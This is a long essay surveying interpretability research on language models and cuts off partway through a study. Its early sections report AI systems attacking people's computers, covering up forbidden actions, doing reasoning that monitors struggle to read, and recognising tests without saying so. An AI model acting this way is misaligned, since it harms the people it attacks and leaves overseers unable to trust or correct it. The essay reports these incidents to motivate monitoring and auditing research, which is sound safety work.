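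One reason is that supervising models by reading what they write may be getting harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a developer can check it for signs of trouble. But Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If models do more of their thinking internally, developers will need monitors that inspect activations directly.

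Another reason is that there are now real incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Developers need to find the causes and explain them to the public. To do this, they often have to work out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which parts of its situation led to the decision.

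This kind of question is much narrower than a request to explain the whole model. If a model deletes a log after breaking a rule, for example, an investigator wants to know whether its activations represented the action as forbidden at that moment. The investigator doesn't need to know how the model adds numbers or plans rhymes. A partial method might well be enough if it is reliable for that case.

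Lindsey's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but it now studies them at several levels of abstraction, whereas the earlier programme concentrated on small components. Its working style differs from DeepMind's. Lindsey told Smith and colleagues that objective tasks are useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during research, and was wary of focusing on them too much. The team prefers to pick an interesting behaviour and try many methods on it until the cause becomes clear. DeepMind's researchers think the team has been unusually successful at this, but they doubt that most others could work with so few restrictions.

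### Reading a middle layer with the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is a good example of the newer work. It reads out the concepts that a model represents at a middle layer, including those that don't appear in its output. When a model completes the sentence about Dallas, for instance, we might hope to see "Texas" at a middle layer, even though the model writes only "Austin".

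The lens is based on derivatives, which measure how much one number changes when another changes slightly. Write *h* for the activations at a middle layer, and *y* for the numbers near the end of the network that determine which words it favours. The Jacobian is the table of all the derivatives of *y* with respect to *h*. For a small change in the activations,

change in *y* ≈ *J* × change in *h*

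The Jacobian is different at each position in each text, because a network isn't linear. The lens therefore averages it over a large number of positions, which gives one fixed table for each layer. In simplified form,

*J̄* = average of ∂*y*/∂*h* over many positions

readout = *J̄h*

To read a new set of activations, researchers multiply it by this table and look at which words score highest. These are the words that such activations would make more likely on average, whether or not the model goes on to write them. Researchers don't need to train a dictionary of features first, and the output is already in words, so nobody has to label it.

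The original lens gives every position the same weight, and some positions have very noisy derivatives. Suppose we look at how one activation affects the score for "Texas". At nine positions the derivative is 2, and at a tenth it is −28. The average is

(9 × 2 − 28) / 10 = −1

so the lens would treat this activation as evidence against "Texas", although it favours the word at nine of the ten positions.

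In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version, the J++ lens, in *Circuits Updates*. It sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, calculates a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. In our example, the tenth position might fall in a cluster with a weight of zero, and the average would return to 2. The J++ lens also calculates the derivatives with layer-wise relevance propagation, an older attribution method, and filters spurious words out of the readout.

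In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, the J++ lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens did. It also did better than the R-lens, an earlier improvement that introduced the new way of calculating the derivatives. The J++ lens is still a single table for each layer, so anyone who uses the original lens can swap in the new one.

The lens uses a single table averaged over contexts, so if an activation favours "Texas" in half of them and counts equally against it in the other half, the effects cancel and the lens misses it. A readout of "Texas" also doesn't show how the model got there from "Dallas", or what it did next. An attribution graph is meant to show those steps, but it takes much more work per prompt. The lens is better suited to a monitor that has to check many activations for a few worrying concepts.

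A second method from Anthropic produces whole descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) starts with two copies of the model being studied. One learns to describe an activation in ordinary language, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The method resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it uses a passage of text instead of a list of features.

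During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents with this tool also did better than those with the alternatives on a benchmark that required them to work out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions. A description could in principle help with the reconstruction and still mislead a reader, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the audit findings with other methods.

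### Out of reach or just less urgent

Most of the two teams' reasons concern priorities. DeepMind's researchers think AGI could plausibly arrive fairly soon, in which case a theory that takes decades would come too late. This is a good reason to work on something else, but it would still hold if researchers were certain to complete the theory in thirty years.

The success of simple methods is also mainly evidence about priorities. If a steering vector does the same job as a large dictionary of features, a safety team should use the steering vector. We learn little from the comparison about whether the features could one day be part of a complete account, but it does weaken the hope that a better description of a model's internals would quickly lead to better tools for controlling it.

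In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that complex systems resist explanation from the bottom up. They say the behaviour of a large network emerges from so many interactions that an account of its parts would be too long for anyone to understand, much as we couldn't understand a storm by following every molecule of air. They would rather start with patterns spread across many neurons and work downwards.

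The argument has some force, because a language model has memorised an enormous number of unrelated facts, and a complete explanation presumably has to include them all. No theory will let us derive the capital of Texas from the capital of California, for example. So if "complete explanation" means something that one person could read and remember, it is probably unattainable for any large model.

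An explanation doesn't have to be small enough for one person to know all of it. Nobody knows every line of a large operating system, yet engineers can look up any part and work out what it does. A searchable account of a model, which AI agents could help write and check, might let researchers do the same for the model. Researchers can also record every activation in a neural network and repeat any experiment exactly, which they can't do with storms or brains. And some complex systems do have simple laws that connect the parts to the whole. The gas laws, for example, summarise the motion of huge numbers of particles.

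The technical evidence for impossibility is limited too. The proofs that circuit discovery is intractable concern the hardest possible networks, which may not resemble trained ones. Small errors that add up across layers are a more worrying obstacle, because researchers have found them in real models. These errors make present methods seem inadequate for a complete explanation, but they don't show that every method will fail the same way.

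Smith and colleagues say that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels far out of reach after years of work by talented people. This slow progress should lower our estimate of the chance of success in the next few years. It is much weaker evidence about what is possible in the long run, since researchers may have chosen the wrong units of analysis.

### What practical tasks might miss

One argument against the shift is that the uses of basic theory are rarely clear in advance. Newton could hardly have predicted what mechanics would make possible, and if he had considered only projects with practical uses within ten years, he might not have worked on it. Similarly, researchers who require a practical justification for every project may reject the ones that would have mattered most.

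Smith and colleagues accept that this might be right, and agree that part of the field should follow its curiosity. But they argue that many researchers already prefer basic science because they enjoy it, so the next researcher who is free to choose would probably do more good on a practical problem. This seems reasonable as advice to individuals, though the balance between basic and practical work could change quickly if the largest teams all followed it. The example of Newton also doesn't help us predict which of today's theories will succeed, because we mostly remember the past theories that did.

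A more specific worry is that researchers can succeed at practical tasks by controlling a model without understanding it. Subtracting a direction from the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its test results more informative but didn't explain how the model recognises a test. A future model might represent its awareness of being tested in a way the method misses, and without an explanation nobody would know when to expect this. Researchers would also get no warning from the task, because they would already have recorded it as a success.

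DeepMind's researchers recognise a version of this problem. Their example is a lie detector that catches a model only when the model writes something like "I should lie now". The detector could score perfectly on a test of such cases and still miss real deception. They advise researchers to ask regularly how success on a task could fail to advance the goal behind it, and to replace the task when that happens.

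They also point out that a task can test understanding directly if researchers use an explanation to predict something that isn't obvious, then check whether it happens. This is close to what a theory of interpretability would have to do, and it answers part of the objection. But each prediction tests one explanation of one behaviour, and does not supply a rule for combining explanations.

The two approaches may depend on each other. The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn thought that a paradigm wins acceptance by solving a few problems that researchers consider urgent. If he was right, a theory of whole models will need some practical successes before many people adopt it, and shared tasks would at least give researchers a way to compare rival theories.

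### Neurons that may already be legible

Both teams made their decisions after years of trying to untangle networks with learned dictionaries. That effort rested on the belief that a network's own neurons are too confusing to study directly. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this belief was largely mistaken. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and helped write *Zoom In*, which made famous the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

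Researchers had taken neurons that respond to both cats and cars as a sign of superposition. If that were true, the combination would be arbitrary, and nobody could learn much from it. Cammarata now thinks the standard examples of superposition in vision models were errors.

In one circuit, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. Olah and Cammarata had assumed that the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover. But Cammarata reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the structure that such storage would require.

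Cammarata proposes "recursive generalization" in place of superposition. In this account, a neuron starts with one job and develops related ones during training. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so the neuron would look arbitrary to someone who saw only the final result. On this account, researchers can explain a strange mixture of jobs by recovering its history. The cat-and-car neuron would fit only if one of its jobs grew out of the other, or both grew out of something they share.

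Cammarata also blames the design of InceptionV1, the image model in which researchers found these examples. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the model with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally easy to interpret. The smaller ones used broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. Under superposition, the smaller networks should have had more neurons that mix unrelated concepts, so this is fairly strong evidence against superposition in this kind of model.

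The results for language models are more preliminary. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts these two "poles" separately. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model with about 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, OpenAI researchers found that only about 1.7% of neurons in an earlier model were interpretable, even by their most generous measure.

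These percentages depend on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It has one job if only strong activations count, but might have several if weak ones count too. Cammarata acknowledges this and doesn't want readers to rely heavily on a single score.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested the idea more carefully on another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). They asked whether strong activations account for most of a neuron's effect, and whether a short description of the neuron is accurate enough to predict those activations.

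| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run | The model's prediction error rose by 2.9% |
| Use a description to predict whether a neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy when the alternative was random text |
| Replace a neuron's strong activations with values guessed from its description | Repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired after removing the neuron |
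| Write text to activate a neuron from its description | Activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of text |

The third result is the most impressive, because a vague description wouldn't give the right values token by token. The 95% is less demanding than it sounds, because random text is an easy comparison. A description as loose as "places in America" might pick out the passages that activate a neuron for Colorado. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons have unrelated functions. They argue that a neuron's important activations serve a small number of functions that a short description can capture, which is a more modest claim than the title of Cammarata's essay.

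The essay soon attracted attention outside the field. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing whether to acquire Goodfire or partner with it.

One of the first replies came from the blogger testingthewaters (2026), who praised the experiments in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* but regretted that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the methods work on those laboratories' unpublished designs. The blogger also returned to the original motive for interpretability, which was that researchers hoped to anticipate the new and sometimes harmful ways models behave in unexpected situations.

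That standard is difficult for descriptions of neurons to meet. Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions that AI agents wrote by experimenting on each neuron. A description that passes their tests could still fail on a strange prompt that nobody has tried, and a safety investigator is likely to care most about such prompts.

If Cammarata is right about nearly every neuron, one of the main reasons for thinking that complete explanation is out of reach would disappear. Researchers could start from units that the network already has, and wouldn't need to ask whether those units were artifacts of a dictionary. But they would only have a list of parts, and would still have to explain how the neurons work together. What a safety team should do first would also still depend on whether clear neurons are more useful than the alternatives.

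Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested that in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They chose neurons in open models based on what activates them and what they add to the output, partly using the Jacobian lens. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as using trained methods, and required no extra training.

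Seeing which neurons had changed also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately altered. In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to have hidden the knowledge without removing it, and the neurons helped show how.

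## Levels of analysis borrowed from neuroscience and philosophy

Even a reliable description of every neuron would leave open what the neurons accomplish together. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty with brains, and some interpretability researchers have borrowed their ways of dealing with it. The most influential comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who in 1982 described three levels at which we can understand any machine that processes information:

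- computational: what the machine computes, and why that is the appropriate thing to compute;
- algorithmic: how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and what steps lead from one to the other;
- implementation: how physical parts carry out those steps.

### Clock arithmetic at three levels

Suppose a small network has learned to add hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 = 2. This is modular addition, one of the most studied tasks in interpretability.

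At the computational level, the network takes two numbers from 0 to 11 and returns the remainder when their sum is divided by 12. It does this because training rewarded correct answers. We can use this description to identify errors, but not to determine whether the network has memorised all 144 answers or calculates them.

The algorithmic level separates these cases. The networks that researchers have studied turn numbers into angles. If each hour is 30 degrees, 9 becomes 270 and 5 becomes 150. The total is 420, or 60 after a full turn, which is 2 o'clock. The network does this at several speeds *k* at once and gives each possible answer *c* a score:

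score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(30° × *k* × (*a* + *b* − *c*))

With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer scores 1 and the hour next to it scores 0.87, so the margin is small. If the network also uses *k* = 5, the right answer scores 2 and no other answer scores more than 1. The algorithm also lets us predict the effect of interventions. If we rotate the representation of 9 forward by an hour, the network should answer 3, which we would have no reason to expect if it had memorised a table.

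At the implementation level, we can identify which neurons and weights to change in such an experiment, and where the network only approximates the algorithm. For example, combining two angles involves multiplying numbers, which a layer of simple neurons has to approximate.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, place mechanistic interpretability at the algorithmic level. We could in principle write a whole language model as one enormous formula, but they think this would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular situation.

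### Lessons from speech and brain maps

*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) argues that interpretability researchers are repeating some of neuroscience's mistakes. In many studies, researchers find a part of a network that affects a behaviour and treat this as an explanation. Neuroscientists had long known which brain circuits help process speech, but they understood what each part did much better after proposing a sequence of computational steps. Similarly, researchers found middle layers of a language model that carry facts, but knowing the location turned out to be little help in editing those facts.

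A hypothesis about what operation a system performs can also help researchers choose which units to study. Researchers often study neurons or layers because earlier studies did. Speech scientists had reason to think that the brain must cut a stream of sound into segments, which helped them choose what to measure. They made progress on how the brain does this when they studied the rhythms of large groups of neurons rather than the wiring of individual circuits.

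Vilas and colleagues are also sceptical of purely bottom-up work. Supporters of detailed brain maps, such as the Human Connectome Project's, expected the maps to reveal how cognition works, but one critic said they "overpromised and underdelivered". Brain circuits rarely correspond one-to-one with mental operations. Researchers also cannot examine every part under every condition, so even those who claim to have no theory rely on unstated assumptions about where to look.

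Their own framework has four levels. Between the algorithm and its implementation they put "primitives", basic operations that a trained network uses repeatedly. Their main example is recalling facts, which fits the last step of the Dallas sentence well. Marr and Tomaso Poggio had a similar extra level in 1976, but later authors dropped it.

| Level | "The capital of Texas is" |
|---|---|
| Computational | Given a subject and a relation, return the attribute that completes a true fact |
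| Algorithmic | Raise the scores of words associated with the subject, with the relation and with both together, add them up, and choose the highest |
| Primitive | A memory that pairs a pattern to detect with information to output |
| Implementation | The processing and attention layers that can store such pairs |

"Texas" might raise the scores of "Austin" and "Houston", and "capital" those of "Austin" and "Paris". Only "Austin" benefits from both. To develop and test an explanation of this kind, Vilas and colleagues would have researchers do the following:

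1. Define the ability precisely, and check that this kind of network could have it at all.
2. Propose an algorithm, the primitives it needs and the parts that implement them.
3. Derive a prediction from each piece of the proposal that would probably fail if that piece were wrong.
4. Test the proposal in conditions that help or hinder the behaviour, and on prompts like those of ordinary users.
5. Find out whether it holds for other subjects, training runs and sizes of model.
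6. When the evidence changes one level, revise the others to match.

Researchers can then test one explanation against several kinds of evidence. Mathematical results about what transformers can compute may rule out the computational description. Custom datasets can show whether the model is recalling facts or using a shortcut. Researchers can inspect the weights to see whether one matrix responds to "Texas" and the next raises the scores of words associated with Texas. The explanation should also distinguish between kinds of failure. A model may fail to name a capital because it never learned the fact or because a confusing prompt kept it from recalling the fact. Presumably, the stored pair is missing in the first case and inactive in the second.

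The requirement in step 3 comes from the idea of a severe test, one that would probably expose a false explanation. At a minimum, a prediction should fail on an untrained network. The non-linear translations that also fitted random networks would not meet this standard. Causal abstraction is still useful for checking that an algorithm matches its implementation, but only if the test is severe.

### Explanations that a model already contains

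Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, draw on the philosophy of science instead. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it meets four conditions:

- It is about the model, not the system around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the model, not to convenient fictions.
- It gives a causal chain from start to finish, without gaps.
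- It makes predictions that could turn out to be false.

For example, we can explain why a metal rod grew longer by citing the law that metals expand when heated. A mechanistic explanation would instead be that the heated atoms vibrate more, which increases the average distance between them.

The conditions assume that the model contains something definite to find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can generalise only by picking up real structure from its training data, so its internal computations are an implicit explanation of its outputs. They think researchers should try to recover that explanation. They call an explanation faithful if it matches the model's activations at every layer, not just its final output.

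They defend this by adapting a well-known philosophical argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. They argue that networks predict new data so well that their representations probably correspond to something in the world. By the same reasoning, if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer and survives interventions, it is probably close to the network's own.

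The second application is weaker, because an explanation can succeed without a miracle if many others would succeed too, as they did for the XOR network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also conclude that the network's own explanation is unique, which doesn't follow from its success. They accept that some networks have only memorised answers or learned a collection of faulty rules of thumb, and that these may contain little worth recovering.

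People might also be unable to understand what they recover, because a model could rely on "alien concepts" that nobody can translate into human terms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism expresses the hope that this is rare. Its weak form holds that people can understand most of a model's important behaviour, and its strong form that they can understand all of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue for either form, but ask others to prove or refute them.

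### Criteria for choosing between explanations

Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations*, collects more than a dozen criteria from four philosophical traditions. They include familiar ones such as accuracy and internal consistency, as well as simplicity, appeal to general laws, and "fruitfulness", which is an explanation's ability to predict things it wasn't designed to explain.

Co-explanation measures how well an explanation connects separate observations. For two observations it is

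log₂ [ *P*(*x*₁ and *x*₂ | *E*) / ( *P*(*x*₁ | *E*) × *P*(*x*₂ | *E*) ) ]

where *P*(*x* | *E*) is the probability of *x* if explanation *E* is true. Suppose two neurons each fire on half of all inputs. An explanation that treats them separately gives a probability of ¼ that both fire, and scores 0. One on which they always fire together gives ½, and scores log₂ 2 = 1 if we then see both fire.

A good explanation should also be hard to vary, which means that no small change to it would improve

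log₂ *P*(data | *E*) − length of *E* in bits

This penalises exceptions added to explain away awkward results. An exception that adds 20 bits to the explanation is worthwhile only if it makes the data about a million times more probable.

By these criteria, the common methods do badly at unification, and few general laws describe which circuits a network will contain or how they relate. Sparse autoencoders usually measure simplicity by the number of active features, but *Evaluating Explanations* reports that measuring it by the length of the whole description avoided unwanted feature splitting.

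### Two explanations of a network that combines shuffles

The paper's opening example is a dispute about a small network that combines permutations, which we can think of as shuffles of five cards. The network receives two of the 120 possible shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in order.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extends the method for clock arithmetic. We can write a rotation as a matrix, and we can do the same with a shuffle. On this explanation, the network looks up matrices for shuffles *a* and *b*, multiplies them, and picks the shuffle *c* with the highest value of

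trace(*M*ₐ *M*_b *M*_c⁻¹)

where the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. For rotations, this reduces to the cosine formula for the clock, apart from a factor of 2.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) studied the same kind of network and found almost no evidence that it multiplies matrices. They think each neuron checks a simple fact, such as whether the ace ends up on top. For example, the five positions in the pack might have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The neuron takes the value of the position where the first shuffle puts the ace and subtracts the value of the position from which the second shuffle takes the new top card. If the result is 0, the positions match and the ace ends up on top. If the first shuffle puts the ace third and the second takes the fourth card, the result is 0 − (−2) = 2, so the ace is somewhere else.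 There are 25 facts of this kind, and together they identify the combined shuffle.

These neurons output 0 for any negative input, so one neuron's output doesn't always distinguish a match from a mismatch. Stander and colleagues reasoned that the network would do better if the neurons made negative inputs positive instead. They made this change in 128 trained networks, and the average error measure fell from about two millionths to less than a trillionth. The matrix explanation gives no reason to expect this improvement.

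A rough application of the criteria gives a split decision.

| Criterion | Matrix explanation | Card-position explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Causal chain without gaps | Doesn't say how the neurons multiply | Clear for one neuron, vague about how neurons combine |
| Simplicity | One formula | One rule, with many kinds of fact to check |
| Unification | Also covers clock arithmetic | Tested on shuffles of five and six cards |
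| Fruitfulness | Didn't predict the improvement | Predicted the improvement |
| Hard to vary | Fits any way of multiplying | Fits many different choices of weights |

*Evaluating Explanations* treats simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important criteria, but here they favour different explanations or neither. There is no set way to weigh the criteria against each other, so two researchers could apply them honestly and disagree. The formulas don't help much either, because an explanation in words doesn't assign probabilities to data.

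Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) moved the dispute forward with a better explanation in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. They found that both groups had noticed something true. The network stores a set of vectors that each shuffle only rearranges, much as turning a cube can swap its corners and leave the cube looking the same. For five cards, a typical set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and the network has a neuron for each pair of them. A neuron's response to a shuffle fits this pattern if and only if it has both of the properties the earlier groups described.

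Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into compact proofs of accuracy for 100 networks. Checking every pair of shuffles took an average of 2.2 seconds per network, while a proof based on the new explanation took 0.75 seconds. The new proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks but guaranteed nothing for roughly half. On inspection, many of the networks without a guarantee did not work as the explanation describes. The researchers could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The new explanation also shows why networks learn one family of four-dimensional matrices far more often than another. The common family needs at least 25 neurons, and the rare one needs at least 100.

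They also repeated the earlier interventions on a network that could not have been checking card positions. The results pointed in the same direction as before, so those interventions were not severe tests.

Everyone agreed on what the networks computed and could read every weight, but they disagreed about the algorithm. Marr's three levels clarify what the dispute was about but don't provide a way to settle it.

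### Problems with the borrowed ideas

Marr and Poggio described their levels as nearly independent, but in trained networks they often aren't. The shuffle network needs extra neurons because each neuron discards negative numbers, so a detail of the implementation shapes the algorithm. The number of neurons a method requires also seems to affect which version the network learns. Vilas and colleagues would accept this, since they want researchers to use each level to narrow down the others. They also concede that algorithms and primitives can be hard to tell apart. Authors also define the implementation level differently. For Vilas and colleagues it includes a choice of how to divide up the network, while for Ayonrinde and Jaburi it is the matrix arithmetic and the hardware, about which we already know essentially everything.

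The computational level is even harder to specify for a language model. Clock addition has one obvious description, but a model that answers "Austin" is predicting text, recalling a fact and perhaps helping a user, and each description suggests a different algorithm to look for.

A broader objection is that neuroscience has no integrated theory for interpretability researchers to use. Vilas and colleagues themselves say that many neuroscientists still confuse where a function is located with how it works, and that researchers have promised too much for both top-down and bottom-up programmes. They can fairly reply that interpretability researchers can learn from neuroscience's failures as well as its successes. Networks are also much easier to study than brains, so there is some reason to hope that the same approach will work better on them. But researchers have always had full access to networks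 and still don't understand large models, so poor access can't be neuroscience's only problem.

A framework can organise research without predicting anything. Marr's levels, for example, would fit a network that used angles and one that used a memorised table equally well. Defenders can reasonably leave predictions to the explanations that people build within the framework, but then the levels can't be the missing theory by themselves. *Evaluating Explanations* urges researchers to look for general laws, so that they explain their findings as well as catalogue them. The link between the number of neurons a method needs and how often networks learn it might be a small example of such a law, although Wu and colleagues used it to explain a pattern that others had already observed.

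Some of the follow-up work has come from the same people. Adolfi and Vilas helped write the proofs that finding circuits is intractable, the kind of formal analysis their framework calls for. *Evaluating Explanations* uses the four conditions from its companion paper to decide which explanations are worth comparing. Both works use the frameworks to analyse methods rather than to explain a large model.

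### Several partial theories as the end state

Explanatory pluralists would question whether the field needs a single theory. On their view, a mature science of neural networks might consist of several partial theories, each suited to a particular purpose, with no broader theory unifying them.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi supply some of the best arguments for pluralism, though they hope for more unity themselves. They hold that the best explanation depends on people's existing concepts and goals. Steering a model roughly requires a much less precise explanation than guaranteeing its safety. Explanations of small parts may also never yield explanations of large-scale behaviour, much as quantum mechanics is little help with questions in social science. A pluralist would see this as normal, since chemists and economists make progress without a complete physics. Vilas and colleagues are pluralists only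 about methods, because they want different kinds of evidence to lead to one consistent explanation.

The shuffle network shows the risk of accepting pluralism too early. If researchers had treated the matrix and card-position explanations as two valid perspectives, they might never have found the structure that both had missed. Pluralists can reply that the two explanations had the same purpose and described the same level, so researchers had to compare them as rivals. That seems right, and it limits pluralism to theories that differ in purpose or level.

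Gaps are a more serious problem, because nobody can rule out a hidden goal without knowing what all the partial theories leave out. Pluralists could try to map which theory covers which behaviour, but they would need rules for where each theory applies and what to do when two conflict. Those rules would already be a modest version of the integrated theory that pluralists consider unnecessary.

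## Theories that start from training and data

Most of the proposals so far start from a finished network and work backwards. But a network gets its internal structure from its data and training, and both may be easier to describe than the network itself. Someone who understood both well enough could, in principle, work out what a network contains before looking inside it.

Researchers have taken three main approaches that start from training and data. Computational mechanics derives what a network should represent from the structure of its data. Singular learning theory describes which solutions learning favours. Learning mechanics, the broadest, is a proposed physics of the whole training process.

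### Beliefs about a hidden state

Suppose a machine prints a 0, then a 1, then a random digit (0 or 1 with equal probability), and repeats this forever. It has three hidden states, one for each step in the cycle. A reader who starts in the middle can't see which state the machine is in, but can work out how likely each one is.

| Digits seen so far | Fixed 0 comes next | Fixed 1 comes next | Random digit comes next |
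|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Each row is a belief η, and each new digit *x* changes it by the same rule:

η′ = η*T*ₓ / (sum of the entries of η*T*ₓ)

*T*ₓ is a table of the probabilities that the machine prints *x* and moves from one given state to another. Dividing by the sum makes the new probabilities add up to 1, so we can draw each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. The data source determines which points a reader can reach, and therefore the shape those points form.

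In computational mechanics, which began as a study of the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, an optimal predictor has to keep track of these beliefs. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, therefore predicted that a transformer trained on such a source would contain the same shape. This isn't obvious, because a transformer is trained only to predict the next token, and different beliefs can give the same probabilities for that token. In the first, third and fourth rows of the table, 0 and 1 are equally likely to come next, but the rows differ on the digit after that. It must be 0 if the reader has seen "0, 1", and it is 1 with probability 3/4 if the reader has seen "1, 0". A network that merged these beliefs would lose information it needs to predict that later digit.

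For their main test, they used a source with three hidden states that prints the letters A, B and C. The correct beliefs about the source's hidden state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a small transformer on the letters, recorded its 64 final-layer activations on every input, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the correct beliefs. The map's output closely resembled the predicted fractal.

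A linear map with 64 input dimensions can fit many patterns by chance, so the researchers ran several controls. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the fractal collapsed to a point at the centre of the triangle. A map fitted on 20% of the inputs also worked on the other 80%. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so it did not come from the network's design.

Another source had 36 possible beliefs, many of which led to the same prediction for the next token. Distances between beliefs in the transformer matched distances between the true beliefs with an *R*² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, but matched distances between next-token predictions with an *R*² of only 0.31. The network was storing more than it needed for its next output, although Shai and colleagues found this arrangement of beliefs only when they combined the activations from all the layers.

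This is stronger evidence than most interpretability experiments provide, because the data source fixed the shape in advance and the prediction could easily have failed. The result wasn't mathematically guaranteed, since someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts the second source perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly. But the experiment shows only that the beliefs can be read from the activations. Shai and colleagues didn't look for a circuit that updates the beliefs, or test whether the network uses them.

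### From toy sources to ordinary text

Ordinary text depends on many hidden factors at once, such as its subject, its grammar and its author's mood. Two independent factors with three states each have nine joint states, so a joint belief about them varies in eight dimensions. Separate beliefs about the two factors vary in only two dimensions each, or four in total, and this gap grows exponentially with the number of factors.

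In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on five such sources, merging their outputs into single tokens. Joint beliefs about all five sources would vary in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each would vary in 10 in total. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135 to account for the same share. The model also represented the sources in roughly perpendicular parts of the activation space.

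They then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the sources separately would lose information. The network still compressed its activations to about ten dimensions early in training and expanded them only later. When few tokens were replaced, it hardly expanded them at all. Transformers therefore seem biased toward learning separate parts, even when this makes them somewhat less accurate.

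These results suggest that if the sources are independent once we know the tokens, we can explain each one separately and combine the explanations without losing information. The results also suggest that the natural unit of a network might be a small subspace instead of a single direction. Directions within such a subspace overlap because they represent similar predictions, not because the network has run out of room, as superposition would imply.

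A good prediction of a transformer's representations has to take into account its architecture as well as its training data. A reader updates a belief one token at a time, but a transformer's attention layers look back at many earlier tokens at once. Simplex (2025), the group behind much of this research, describes this mismatch as a deep tension in the original results. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) addresses it with a theory of how attention modifies the ideal updates.

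The most obvious objection is that all these sources are artificial. The 2024 experiments used three to five hidden states and a vocabulary of two or three tokens, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000. Shai and colleagues replied that any set of token sequences can be described as the output of a machine with hidden states, if we allow infinitely many states. That is true but doesn't help much, because nobody can calculate a shape from a machine they can't write down. Shai and colleagues also accept that beliefs about real text would need more dimensions than a network has. The network would have to compress them, and the theory doesn't yet predict what it would discard. In the later paper they see this need to compress as a reason to expect separate parts in large models too, which is plausible but untested.

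Two recent studies come closer to real language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) had the language model Gemma-2-2B write 400,000 short documents while nudging its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. At each token, the active direction had a 5% chance of changing to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a new model with 110 million parameters on the text alone.

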